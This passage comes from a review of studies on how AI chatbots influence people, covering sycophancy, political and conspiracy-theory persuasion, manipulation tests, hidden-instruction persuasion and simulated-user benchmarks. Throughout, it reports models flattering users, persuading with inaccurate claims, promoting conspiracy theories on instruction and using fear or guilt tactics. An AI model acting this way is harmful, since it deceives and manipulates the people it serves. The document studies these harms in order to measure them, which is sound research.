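Both studies suggest that flattery influenced people more through the facts and arguments that came with it than through the compliments. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues told some chatbots to provide facts and others to agree or disagree without them. The flattering and disagreeable chatbots differed in how extreme they made people's views only when they provided facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people's decisions were more closely related to the balance of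 arguments than to flattering language. A developer who removed the compliments but left the one-sided arguments might therefore change the tone of the advice more than its effect.

### Do users want more flattery?

If users reward flattery, competition could push developers to make their chatbots more flattering. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred flattering chatbots to disagreeable ones, and people in the studies of personal advice also tended to favor the flattering version.

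Conlon and Schwardmann found no such demand. After each chat, people rated the conversation and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, knowing that their choice might count. They rated the more flattering version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this result was borderline. These differences are tiny, but they run against the idea that people prefer a more flattering chatbot. The underlying model mattered more to people. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 than if it ran on GPT-4o.

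The November 2026 study *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* helps reconcile these results because it included an ordinary chatbot as well as more and less flattering ones. Two researchers at Duke University set up four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, one to flatter mildly, and one to flatter strongly, and gave the fourth no special instructions. They then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one version.

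In a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up correct 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly flattering one. But people who talked to the accurate version were less satisfied, rating it 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary version. They also rated it less respectful and less trustworthy. The two flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these ratings.

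The studies suggest that people dislike it when a chatbot flatters them less than usual but gain little when it flatters them more. The flattering versions did better than versions that were disagreeable, critical or stripped of validation, but they had no clear advantage over an ordinary chatbot, which already flatters. But the Duke study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. Its accurate version may also have sounded colder, so people may have disliked its tone rather than its independence.

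What people want probably depends on the task too. In many of the economic decisions, people earned a bonus for a good answer, which gave them a reason to value useful advice over pleasant advice. Someone asking for advice after an argument with their sister has no such incentive.

Approval was also a poor guide to results in the Duke study. The version people liked least was no worse at helping another 198 people improve emails they had written. People changed their opinions in around 37% of discussions, with little difference between the four versions. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accurate version and 4% with the ordinary one, though this difference was less certain after correcting for the number of tests.

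Developers don't seem to be increasing flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this slant has shown no significant trend since 2024. Their ordinary chatbot was more slanted than about three quarters of these models, so its good results weren't due to unusually balanced advice.

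Flattery could persist even if nobody wanted it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) describes a mechanism in which users check an answer less carefully when it confirms what they expected, without rewarding agreement itself. If a chatbot confirms that your contract is valid, you may sign it, but if it says the contract is void, you will probably ask a lawyer. You are then more likely to catch a mistaken "void" than a mistaken "valid", so agreeing is safer for a model that has learned to avoid being caught in errors.

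## Experiments on political and factual persuasion

A flattering chatbot favors whatever view its user already holds. A chatbot can also favor the same position with every user, and most research on political persuasion concerns this second kind of influence.

In this research, ability is how much a model can persuade people when someone tells it to, and tendency is how much it persuades them when nobody has. Only evidence about tendency bears directly on character. A model that a campaign can use to shift voters by ten points might still give those voters balanced answers when they ask about the election themselves. Ability matters mainly because it limits how much harm a bad tendency could do.

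### Four ways to make a model more persuasive

The main evidence on models' ability to persuade comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), which Science published in December 2025. Its three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political positions on subjects such as healthcare, housing and immigration. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to persuade them of it, and rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. This effect averaged 9.4 points across versions of the chatbot.

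The researchers then looked for what made models more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without the change | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 | 15% |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 | 32% |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 | 6% |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 | 27% |
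| Personalization | 0.4 | 8.5 | 5% |

Each of these gains comes from a separate comparison, so they aren't shares of a total. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points.

The training for persuasion used a second model that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A group with little money could therefore build a chatbot about as persuasive as some leading commercial models of the time.

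Ordinary training by developers also affected how persuasive models were. A later version of GPT-4o, from March 2025, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version, although both were the same size. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

Personalization meant giving the model the person's first rating and their reasons for it, or training it on data that included details such as age and political party. It never added more than one point, so chatbots that exploit personal data would still be persuasive, but mostly for other reasons.

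### More claims, and less accurate ones

Models were most persuasive when they made the most claims that someone could check. When researchers compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values, the number of such claims per conversation correlated .77 with the persuasive effect. That estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from .09 to .99, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers varied the model or its training.

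A model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of .84). It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

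False claims may be a byproduct of making many claims, rather than more persuasive than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues favor this explanation, partly because a Llama model told to make up information was no more persuasive than usual. This test is weak because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Stronger evidence is that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive, so a false claim apparently persuades people about as well as a true one.

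### Current models against human persuaders

Newer models can be more persuasive than people who argue for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people had text conversations with either a human or one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without being told which. Every human and model had the task of persuading, so this study also tested ability.

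| Persuader | Average effect on political attitudes, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13 to 14 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Their coaching included practicing against the AI and using a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

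The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. People also rated the limited version as somewhat less enjoyable and understanding, but their ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they felt they had learned.

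People could barely tell when a persuader was misleading them. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated only .05 with how strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

The effects also faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

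In a final experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Unlike the experiment with optimistic and pessimistic fundraising chatbots, this one used real money and had a control group. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable any longer.

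### Matching the chatbot to the user

Personalization can also mean giving the chatbot a personality and opinions like the user's. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026; first released in November 2025), 1,000 people in the UK talked to GPT-5 for three to five minutes about topics such as space exploration and higher taxes on the rich. The researchers randomly assigned the model to be extroverted or introverted, and to argue for or against the proposal.

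People preferred a chatbot that shared their opinion. They found it more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. But their opinions changed more when they talked to one that disagreed with them.

Matching the chatbot's personality to the user's had little benefit. Introverts and extroverts liked the extroverted chatbot equally, and introverts trusted the introverted one less than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that two introverted partners may struggle to keep a conversation going. The two chatbots changed people's opinions by almost exactly the same amount.

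A chatbot that disagrees with you can raise more points you haven't considered, so its larger effect is plausible. But some of the difference could be a statistical artifact. People who give an unusually strong opinion once often give a milder one the next time, whatever happened in between. This would look like movement toward a chatbot that disagreed with them and away from one that agreed. The experiment had no group that answered twice without a conversation, so it couldn't measure the size of this drift.

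A developer who asked users which chatbot had influenced them most might pick the wrong one. GPT-5 was instructed to adopt a particular opinion and personality, so the experiment measured what those instructions could do, not how GPT-5 influences people by default.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

In a 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell substantially, and the effect lasted at least two months. Costello and Pennycook (2026), in *Just the Facts*, put the effect at d = 0.79 and d = 1.15, which is unusually large. They credit the AI's factual counterevidence more than its rapport with people. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that the method also worked on new theories about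 the 2024 attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk.

If the method persuades people through facts, it might work only in favor of the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

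| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |

The models were free to invent evidence, except in the third row. On average, the method strengthened false beliefs about as much as it weakened them. People also rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger when it was promoting a theory.

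The truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Correcting people straight after the conversation also brought their belief in the theory below its starting point. But outside an experiment, someone who has been misled may never receive a correction.

These figures measure ability, but the study also provides evidence of how the models tend to behave, because they didn't all obey the instruction to promote a theory. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to promote it in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94%, Gemini 3 Pro in 88% and GPT-5.2 in only 21%. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to convince. How a model responds to an instruction to mislead someone is part of its character, so the compliance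 rates are more relevant here than the size of the shifts in belief.

The instruction to use only accurate claims worked partly because GPT-4o sometimes refused to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. But it still argued for the theory in 85% of conversations, and people's belief rose on average. Only 6% of its claims were clearly false, down from 23%. It could still mislead people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which researchers call paltering. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little wrong with such a conversation.

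### Scoring a ten-point shift

Imagine that a town's tap water is safe, and two residents each rate the statement "our tap water is safe" at 50 out of 100. One talks to model A and ends up at 60, while the other talks to model B and ends up at 40. If each model was trying to produce the change it produced, both have a persuasive effect of 10 points. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure how much closer each person came to the truth, which here is 100:

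accuracy gain = distance from the truth before − distance from the truth after

Model A: 50 − 40 = +10

Model B: 50 − 60 = −10

The scores may also change with time. Suppose a month later the first resident has drifted back to 54 and the second is at 41, so model A's accuracy gain is 4 points and model B's is −9. The benefit and the harm looked equal at first, but the harm is now more than twice as large.

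Now suppose model A got its ten points by inventing a laboratory report. Its accuracy gain is the same, but the resident is closer to the truth only by luck. The model could have used an equally convincing fake report to claim that the water was poisoned. The method of influence therefore needs its own measure, because a large gain in accuracy could hide a lie if both were combined into one score. That measure could be the share of false claims, or how often the model used pressure or left out important context.

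Many political questions have no correct answer, so researchers can't measure how far people's views are from one. For example, there is no correct level of agreement with a tax on the rich. Researchers can still check a model's claims and whether its effect lasts, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in both of their studies.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In most of these experiments, researchers chose a subject and paid participants to discuss it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 US voters used it for four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal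 basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), and to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally into the conversation.

The opportunity seldom arose, and after five weeks only a third of this group had seen the policy mentioned. The researchers then gave all participants an economics news story and suggested economic topics, and the share rose to 60% by the end.

Hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. In another group, which had used an ordinary chatbot for the experiment's eight weeks, a single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the first effect is equivalent to a swing of about 1 percentage point and the second to about 21.

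Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. If the secret instructions had no effect on the 40% who never saw the policy mentioned, the average effect on the others was:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057

This is still about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were usually brief, and those against the policy often began by acknowledging its benefits. The survey's timing also favored the open conversation, because people answered immediately after it, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old.

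Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Their evidence is good, though it concerns one policy that few people discuss. Since the chatbot was following instructions, they measured its ability to persuade under realistic conditions rather than its tendency to do so. But the result also matters for tendency, because a model with a strong slant on an issue may have little effect on users who never bring it up.

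### Influence without instructions

There is much less evidence about how models influence people without being asked to. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 616 people in the UK, most of whom had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers either instructed the model to hold one of these positions or assigned it no position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

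GPT-4o moved people toward the view that feminism has not gone far enough even when it was assigned no position. It was also more persuasive when told to hold that view than when told to hold the opposite one. This is direct evidence of a tendency, but it comes from one model on one topic that the researchers chose. It doesn't show that the model misled anyone, because people may have changed their minds for good reasons.

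Almost all of the conversations were sycophantic, but sycophancy was not linked to opinion change. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that arguments change opinions, while flattery affects how people experience the conversation. Other experiments on flattery had similar results, but this study had few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison.

A model can influence people even if it answers neutral questions accurately. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of history shifted readers' social and political opinions. This could happen without any attempt to persuade, because a short summary has to leave most things out.

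Two other studies looked for persuasion in what models write, but did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) examined five models and found persuasive techniques in virtually every everyday conversation, mostly appeals to logic and numbers. Its definition of persuasion is broad enough to include a doctor explaining why a patient should take their tablets. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) looked for attempts to change a simulated user's belief. Steering a small Qwen model toward an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating persona hardly changed how often it attempted this, and it never argued for clearly harmful claims.

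### How often a model manipulates, and how well it works

Google DeepMind has measured both a model's behavior and its effect on people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. Manipulation here means influencing people by getting around their ability to reason rather than by giving them evidence and arguments.

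The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The first talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The second talked to a version with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The third read cards with one-sided arguments and used no AI.

A judge model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the version with only a goal. Both versions changed people's views on policy more often than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two versions in how often they did so.

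The chatbots were most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where the version with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. People in India also responded differently from people in the UK and the US, so a developer who tested only one subject in one country could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other groups. These correlations don't show that appeals to fear or guilt make people harder to persuade, because a model may use them when someone is already resisting.

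Google DeepMind (2026) uses these tests in its safety checks and has added a warning level for models that people could misuse to change beliefs on a large scale and cause severe harm. That level concerns ability, while the 8.8% is closer to a measure of tendency because the model chose those tactics itself. But someone else had given the model its goal, so the rate could be much lower in ordinary conversations, where it has no such goal.

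How often a model tries to manipulate people matters for judging its character, even when the attempts fail. A model that tries and fails to frighten people into agreeing has still treated them badly, and a researcher who measured only changes in belief would miss that.

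## Multi-turn tests with simulated users

Researchers can study how often a model mistreats people without letting it mistreat anyone, by having a second language model play the user and watching how the tested model responds. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) notes that studies with people are also expensive, slow and hard to reproduce. Because no person takes part in these conversations, the tests measure conduct that researchers think is likely to affect people, not changes in anyone's beliefs or mood.

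### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Most safety tests check a single reply to a single prompt. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests miss harms that develop gradually. It describes a hypothetical college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Every reply might pass a safety check while the student slowly comes to depend on the companion for decisions and company.

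A slight bias that hardly matters in one reply could, after many repetitions, influence a manager's hiring. Empathetic replies that are harmless individually could together create an unhealthy attachment. Other behavior, such as a model claiming to have human desires, sometimes appears only after a few turns.

There is a simpler reason why longer conversations reveal more problems. Suppose 5% of a model's replies contain excessive praise, and each reply is independent of the others. The chance that a conversation with six replies contains some is:

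1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

The model fails five times as often per conversation as per reply, although its behavior never gets worse. To show that harm builds up, researchers have to count failures and also examine either how the replies change or their combined effect.

### One ImpactBench test from start to finish

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind described here. Each of its 809 metrics is one observable behavior; 460 are desirable and 349 are harmful. The metrics come from 26 smaller benchmarks, some already existing and others submitted by experts.

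In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course, and the tested model should invite them to weigh the options for themselves. A language model first writes a scenario with a person, a reason for asking, and a hidden aim. Here the person wants help choosing, and the hidden aim is to get the tested model to choose for them. The scenario also includes planned moves, called anchors. For instance, the learner might mention at the third turn that the enrollment deadline is close.

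The scenario then gets two versions, one with a learner aged 13 to 17 and one with an adult. The teenager might be in secondary school and the adult in continuing education, but the choice of courses and the hidden aim stay the same.

Claude Sonnet 5 plays the learner. Before each message, it writes a private plan based on the last reply and the next anchor. Software then adds a few typing errors to the message. The tested model sees only the messages. If the tested model avoids giving a recommendation, the learner tries another approach, for up to six turns.

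Finally, GPT-5.6 Luna reads the whole conversation and decides whether the behavior occurred. It doesn't see the hidden aim, and its instructions don't label the behavior as good or bad. A model that only compared the two courses would fail because it wouldn't have asked the learner to think.

Each metric has three such scenarios in two versions, which makes 4,854 scenarios. With ten models, that comes to 48,540 conversations.

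### Results for ten models

The table shows how often each model passed. A higher figure is better in both columns.

| Model | Showed the desirable behavior | Avoided the harmful behavior |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% |
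| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 38.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% |
| Average | 68.7% | 53.1% |

The models differed much more in avoiding harmful behavior than in showing desirable behavior. They did worst on learning, where they showed the desirable behavior 45.9% of the time and avoided the harmful behavior 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay.

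In another conversation, GPT-5.6 Terra helped a user compare a secure job with an offer in another city. It began with a balanced list of considerations. When the user grew impatient, it wrote, "Turn down this offer." It later wrote that it had sounded too certain and went back to discussing the tradeoffs. Checking only the first or last reply would have missed the failure.

It is debatable whether this was a failure. An adult who repeatedly asks for a definite answer might reasonably expect to get one, and refusing could be condescending. ImpactBench's metrics contain many such value judgments. Outside experts judged sample conversations to be an adequate test of the corresponding metric in 20 of 33 cases and an inadequate one in three, and were unsure about the other ten.

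### What a pass rate means

The failure rates don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to make them fail. The researchers' own experts judged that about 71% of a sample of conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model.

Comparing the two columns of the table is also risky. Showing a behavior once in six replies is usually enough for a model to pass a desirable metric or fail a harmful one, so longer conversations tend to raise the first score and lower the second. ImpactBench has rules for conversations in which a model contradicts itself, but these probably don't remove the imbalance. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that the gap doesn't prove that avoiding harmful behavior is harder.

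Each metric's results come from only 60 conversations, six per model. In all but one of the 60, the model encouraged the user to come back or keep talking, so the score for avoiding this was 1.7%. If an ordinary offer of further help counts as encouragement, that definition explains the low score as much as the models' behavior does. On a benchmark about intruding on people's planning, every model failed all seven metrics for harmful behavior in every conversation. The researchers want to recheck the scoring before they attribute this result to the models.

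The comparison between teenagers and adults has the same limitation. Overall, models were 2.7 percentage points better at avoiding harmful behavior with teenagers than with adults. But they were 26.7 points less likely to suggest small steps that a teenager could try alone, a difference of eight conversations out of 30. With so many metrics, a few large differences will appear by chance. The teenage and adult versions of a scenario also differ in setting, so age may not be the cause.

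GPT-5.6 Luna judged its own conversations and came second, and Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in its own conversations and came third. This is a weakness of the test, because model judges tend to favor their own writing. The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. If each of the smaller benchmarks counts equally, Luna drops from second to fourth at avoiding harmful behavior, although Terra stays first.

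The researchers did check Luna against people. Its verdict matched that of most outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Since two raters who guess will sometimes agree, researchers often correct for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement was about 50% here, so κ = (0.833 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.67. This is fairly good agreement, given that pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time on four metrics where several experts rated the same conversations. Using a better judge model wouldn't resolve those disagreements among the experts.

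### Simulated crises based on real cases

ImpactBench grew partly out of an earlier study of people in severe distress, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025). The study began with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot appeared to have contributed to serious harm, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 turned these into 2,160 scenarios by varying the person's age, gender, income and circumstances. The model also wrote the user's messages, which followed clinical descriptions of how each condition gets worse.

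Four models replied to these messages, and GPT-5-mini rated whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It judged that 53% of replies improved the situation, 37% worsened it and 10% did neither. On average, GPT-5 improved the situation in about 87% of its replies, while Euryale, a community-modified model popular for role-play, did so in about 26%.

In one scenario, a teenage girl said she had shoved her father into a table and that he had gone quiet. Google's Gemma 3 praised her for standing up for herself. GPT-5 asked whether he was conscious and breathing, and told her to call emergency services.

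Models responded less well to early signs of trouble. Of the replies that weren't neutral, 52% improved the situation at the first stage of a crisis, compared with 65% at the fourth. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar result from 300 role plays designed by clinicians, in which models handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases.

In its introduction to ImpactBench, the MIT Media Lab cites the 2025 study as showing that models worsened user outcomes in most high-risk scenarios. This overstates the study's results. Some models worsened the situation in more than 70% of their replies to certain kinds of scenario, but across all four models, harmful replies outnumbered helpful ones only for homicide and addiction. The study also rated replies and had no users whose outcomes could get worse.

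GPT-5 wrote all the user's messages in advance, so the simulated person deteriorated whatever the model said. GPT-5-mini rated each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, though it saw a description of the scenario and its expected bad outcome. This kept earlier replies from influencing its rating, but the study couldn't detect harm building up across replies that were acceptable individually. ImpactBench improves on both points because its simulated users react to the model and its judge reads the whole conversation.

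### Messages from real users

Another way to make a test realistic is to start with messages people have sent to chatbots. For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, for opening messages that had led to problematic replies. They kept 322 of these and had models write another 647 by adapting other real messages.

They check the replies against a code of conduct developed with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety specialists. Under the code, a chatbot shouldn't flatter people, claim to have a body or feelings, or offer itself as a replacement for human company, and it should make clear that it is an AI when someone seems to be treating it as a person. Each of the 969 messages comes with the rules that a reply is at risk of breaking, for a total of 3,147 checks. The tested model writes one reply to each message,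 and Claude Opus 4.6 decides which of those rules the reply broke.

In the results published in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 failed 30.7% of the checks and GPT-5.5 failed 27.2%. Newer models have improved unevenly since then. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Grok 4.7 13.8%. Grok 3 had failed 67.3%, the highest rate of the 26 models. Claude Opus 4.6 failed about 31% of the checks with or without more thinking time.

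These rates also exaggerate how often models break the rules in ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues included a check only if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4 had failed it. This may give Grok a slight advantage, since the checks target mistakes made by other companies' models. But it can't explain Grok's large improvement over Grok 3, which took the same test.

The rewritten messages seem realistic. Seven people saw pairs of messages, one real and one rewritten, and tried to pick the real one. When the rewritten message had passed the researchers' filter, they were right only 29% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the rewritten messages looked more real to them than the real ones did. People evidently have wrong expectations about how users write, which is a reason for caution about any test that relies on ratings to show that it is realistic.

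Huang and colleagues later added 229 longer conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had been fine and a later one had broken a rule. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again did best. But Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th, mostly because they flattered users and imitated casual human speech much more often than in their opening replies. This supports Ibrahim and colleagues' argument that tests of single replies can miss problems, although most models ranked similarly in both tests.

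The longer conversations contain real people's messages, but those people were responding to ChatGPT. A kinder or colder reply from the tested model might have led them to write something different next. A simulated user can respond to what the tested model says, but it may not respond as a person would.

### How to validate a simulated test

Experts rated about 81% of a sample of ImpactBench's conversations as realistic. A better check would be to have people and simulated users bring the same problems to the same models and compare the models' scores. The choice of simulated user can change a score a great deal. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that GPT-4o wrote simple and direct messages when playing a user. When GPT-4o was replaced with a model trained to write as people do, the tested assistant's score on coding and math problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Tests of social conduct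 might be affected less, or in the other direction.

Researchers need trials with people to show that a model's conduct has the expected effect, because even a perfect imitation of users couldn't show this. They could randomly assign students to study with different models for a few weeks, then test them without AI. If the students learned more from the models that pass more of ImpactBench's learning metrics, developers would have good reason to trust those metrics. With only ten models, though, the correlation between pass rates and test results would have to be about .63 or higher to be statistically significant. Comparing two versions of one model that differ in a single behavior, as in the month-long trial of friendliness, would be more practical.

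No such trial has yet tested ImpactBench's scores, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call linking them to real outcomes an essential next step. Ibrahim and colleagues report that researchers used experiments with people to validate an earlier simulated-user test of humanlike behavior in models. They argue that once a link between a behavior and its effect is established, a cheap automated test can stand in for further experiments. The link has to be established separately for each behavior, however, so a link for humanlike behavior doesn't validate a metric about financial advice.

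Trials described earlier show that a model's behavior doesn't always have the expected effect on people. In Google DeepMind's experiment, one version of Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as another but was no better at changing people's views on policy. An automated test that counted these tactics would have scored the two versions very differently, but the scores would have been a poor guide to how much each version changed people's opinions.

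### What real conversations add

Records of real conversations can show how often a problem occurs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated, privacy-preserving tools to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

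Suppose someone cares about a forest that developers want to clear. Claude might mislead them about which species live there, persuade them that jobs matter more than they had thought, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they believe. Any of these could lead them to do something they later regret.

Even the most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. This is consistent with ImpactBench, where models failed to avoid harmful behavior in nearly half of the relevant conversations. ImpactBench also counts mild failures, and its conversations are meant to provoke failures, which most people who use Claude aren't trying to do. The problems in real conversations were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships.

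Real conversations also contain behavior that a test designer might not think of. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before replying, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Others called it "Master" and asked its permission to make everyday decisions. ImpactBench's conversations end after six turns, so they can't show what happens over that many exchanges.

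Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. People in several trials also preferred flattering chatbots, so developers who train models on this kind of feedback may reward the behavior they want to prevent. But users choose whether to leave feedback, and those who do may not be typical.

The share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 among those with user feedback. Newer models may have contributed to this, but people may also have begun to trust AI with more personal matters, or different people may have started leaving feedback. A simulated test is better for comparing models because researchers can give an old model and a new one exactly the same scenarios.

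Conversation records rarely show what happened next, which is their greatest weakness. Sharma and colleagues found some direct evidence of harm, including people who sent messages Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". That count leaves out anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude, and anyone who was glad to have sent one. The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't follow a person over several months.

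There is no comparison group either. A person whose conspiracy theory Claude confirmed might have acted on it anyway. The researchers therefore write mainly about potential effects, which makes their measure closer to ImpactBench's than it first appears, since both are judgments about a text. Researchers could learn about outcomes by surveying the same users before and after a period of use, but only a randomized trial could reliably separate Claude's effect from everything else in their lives.

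### The model and the product

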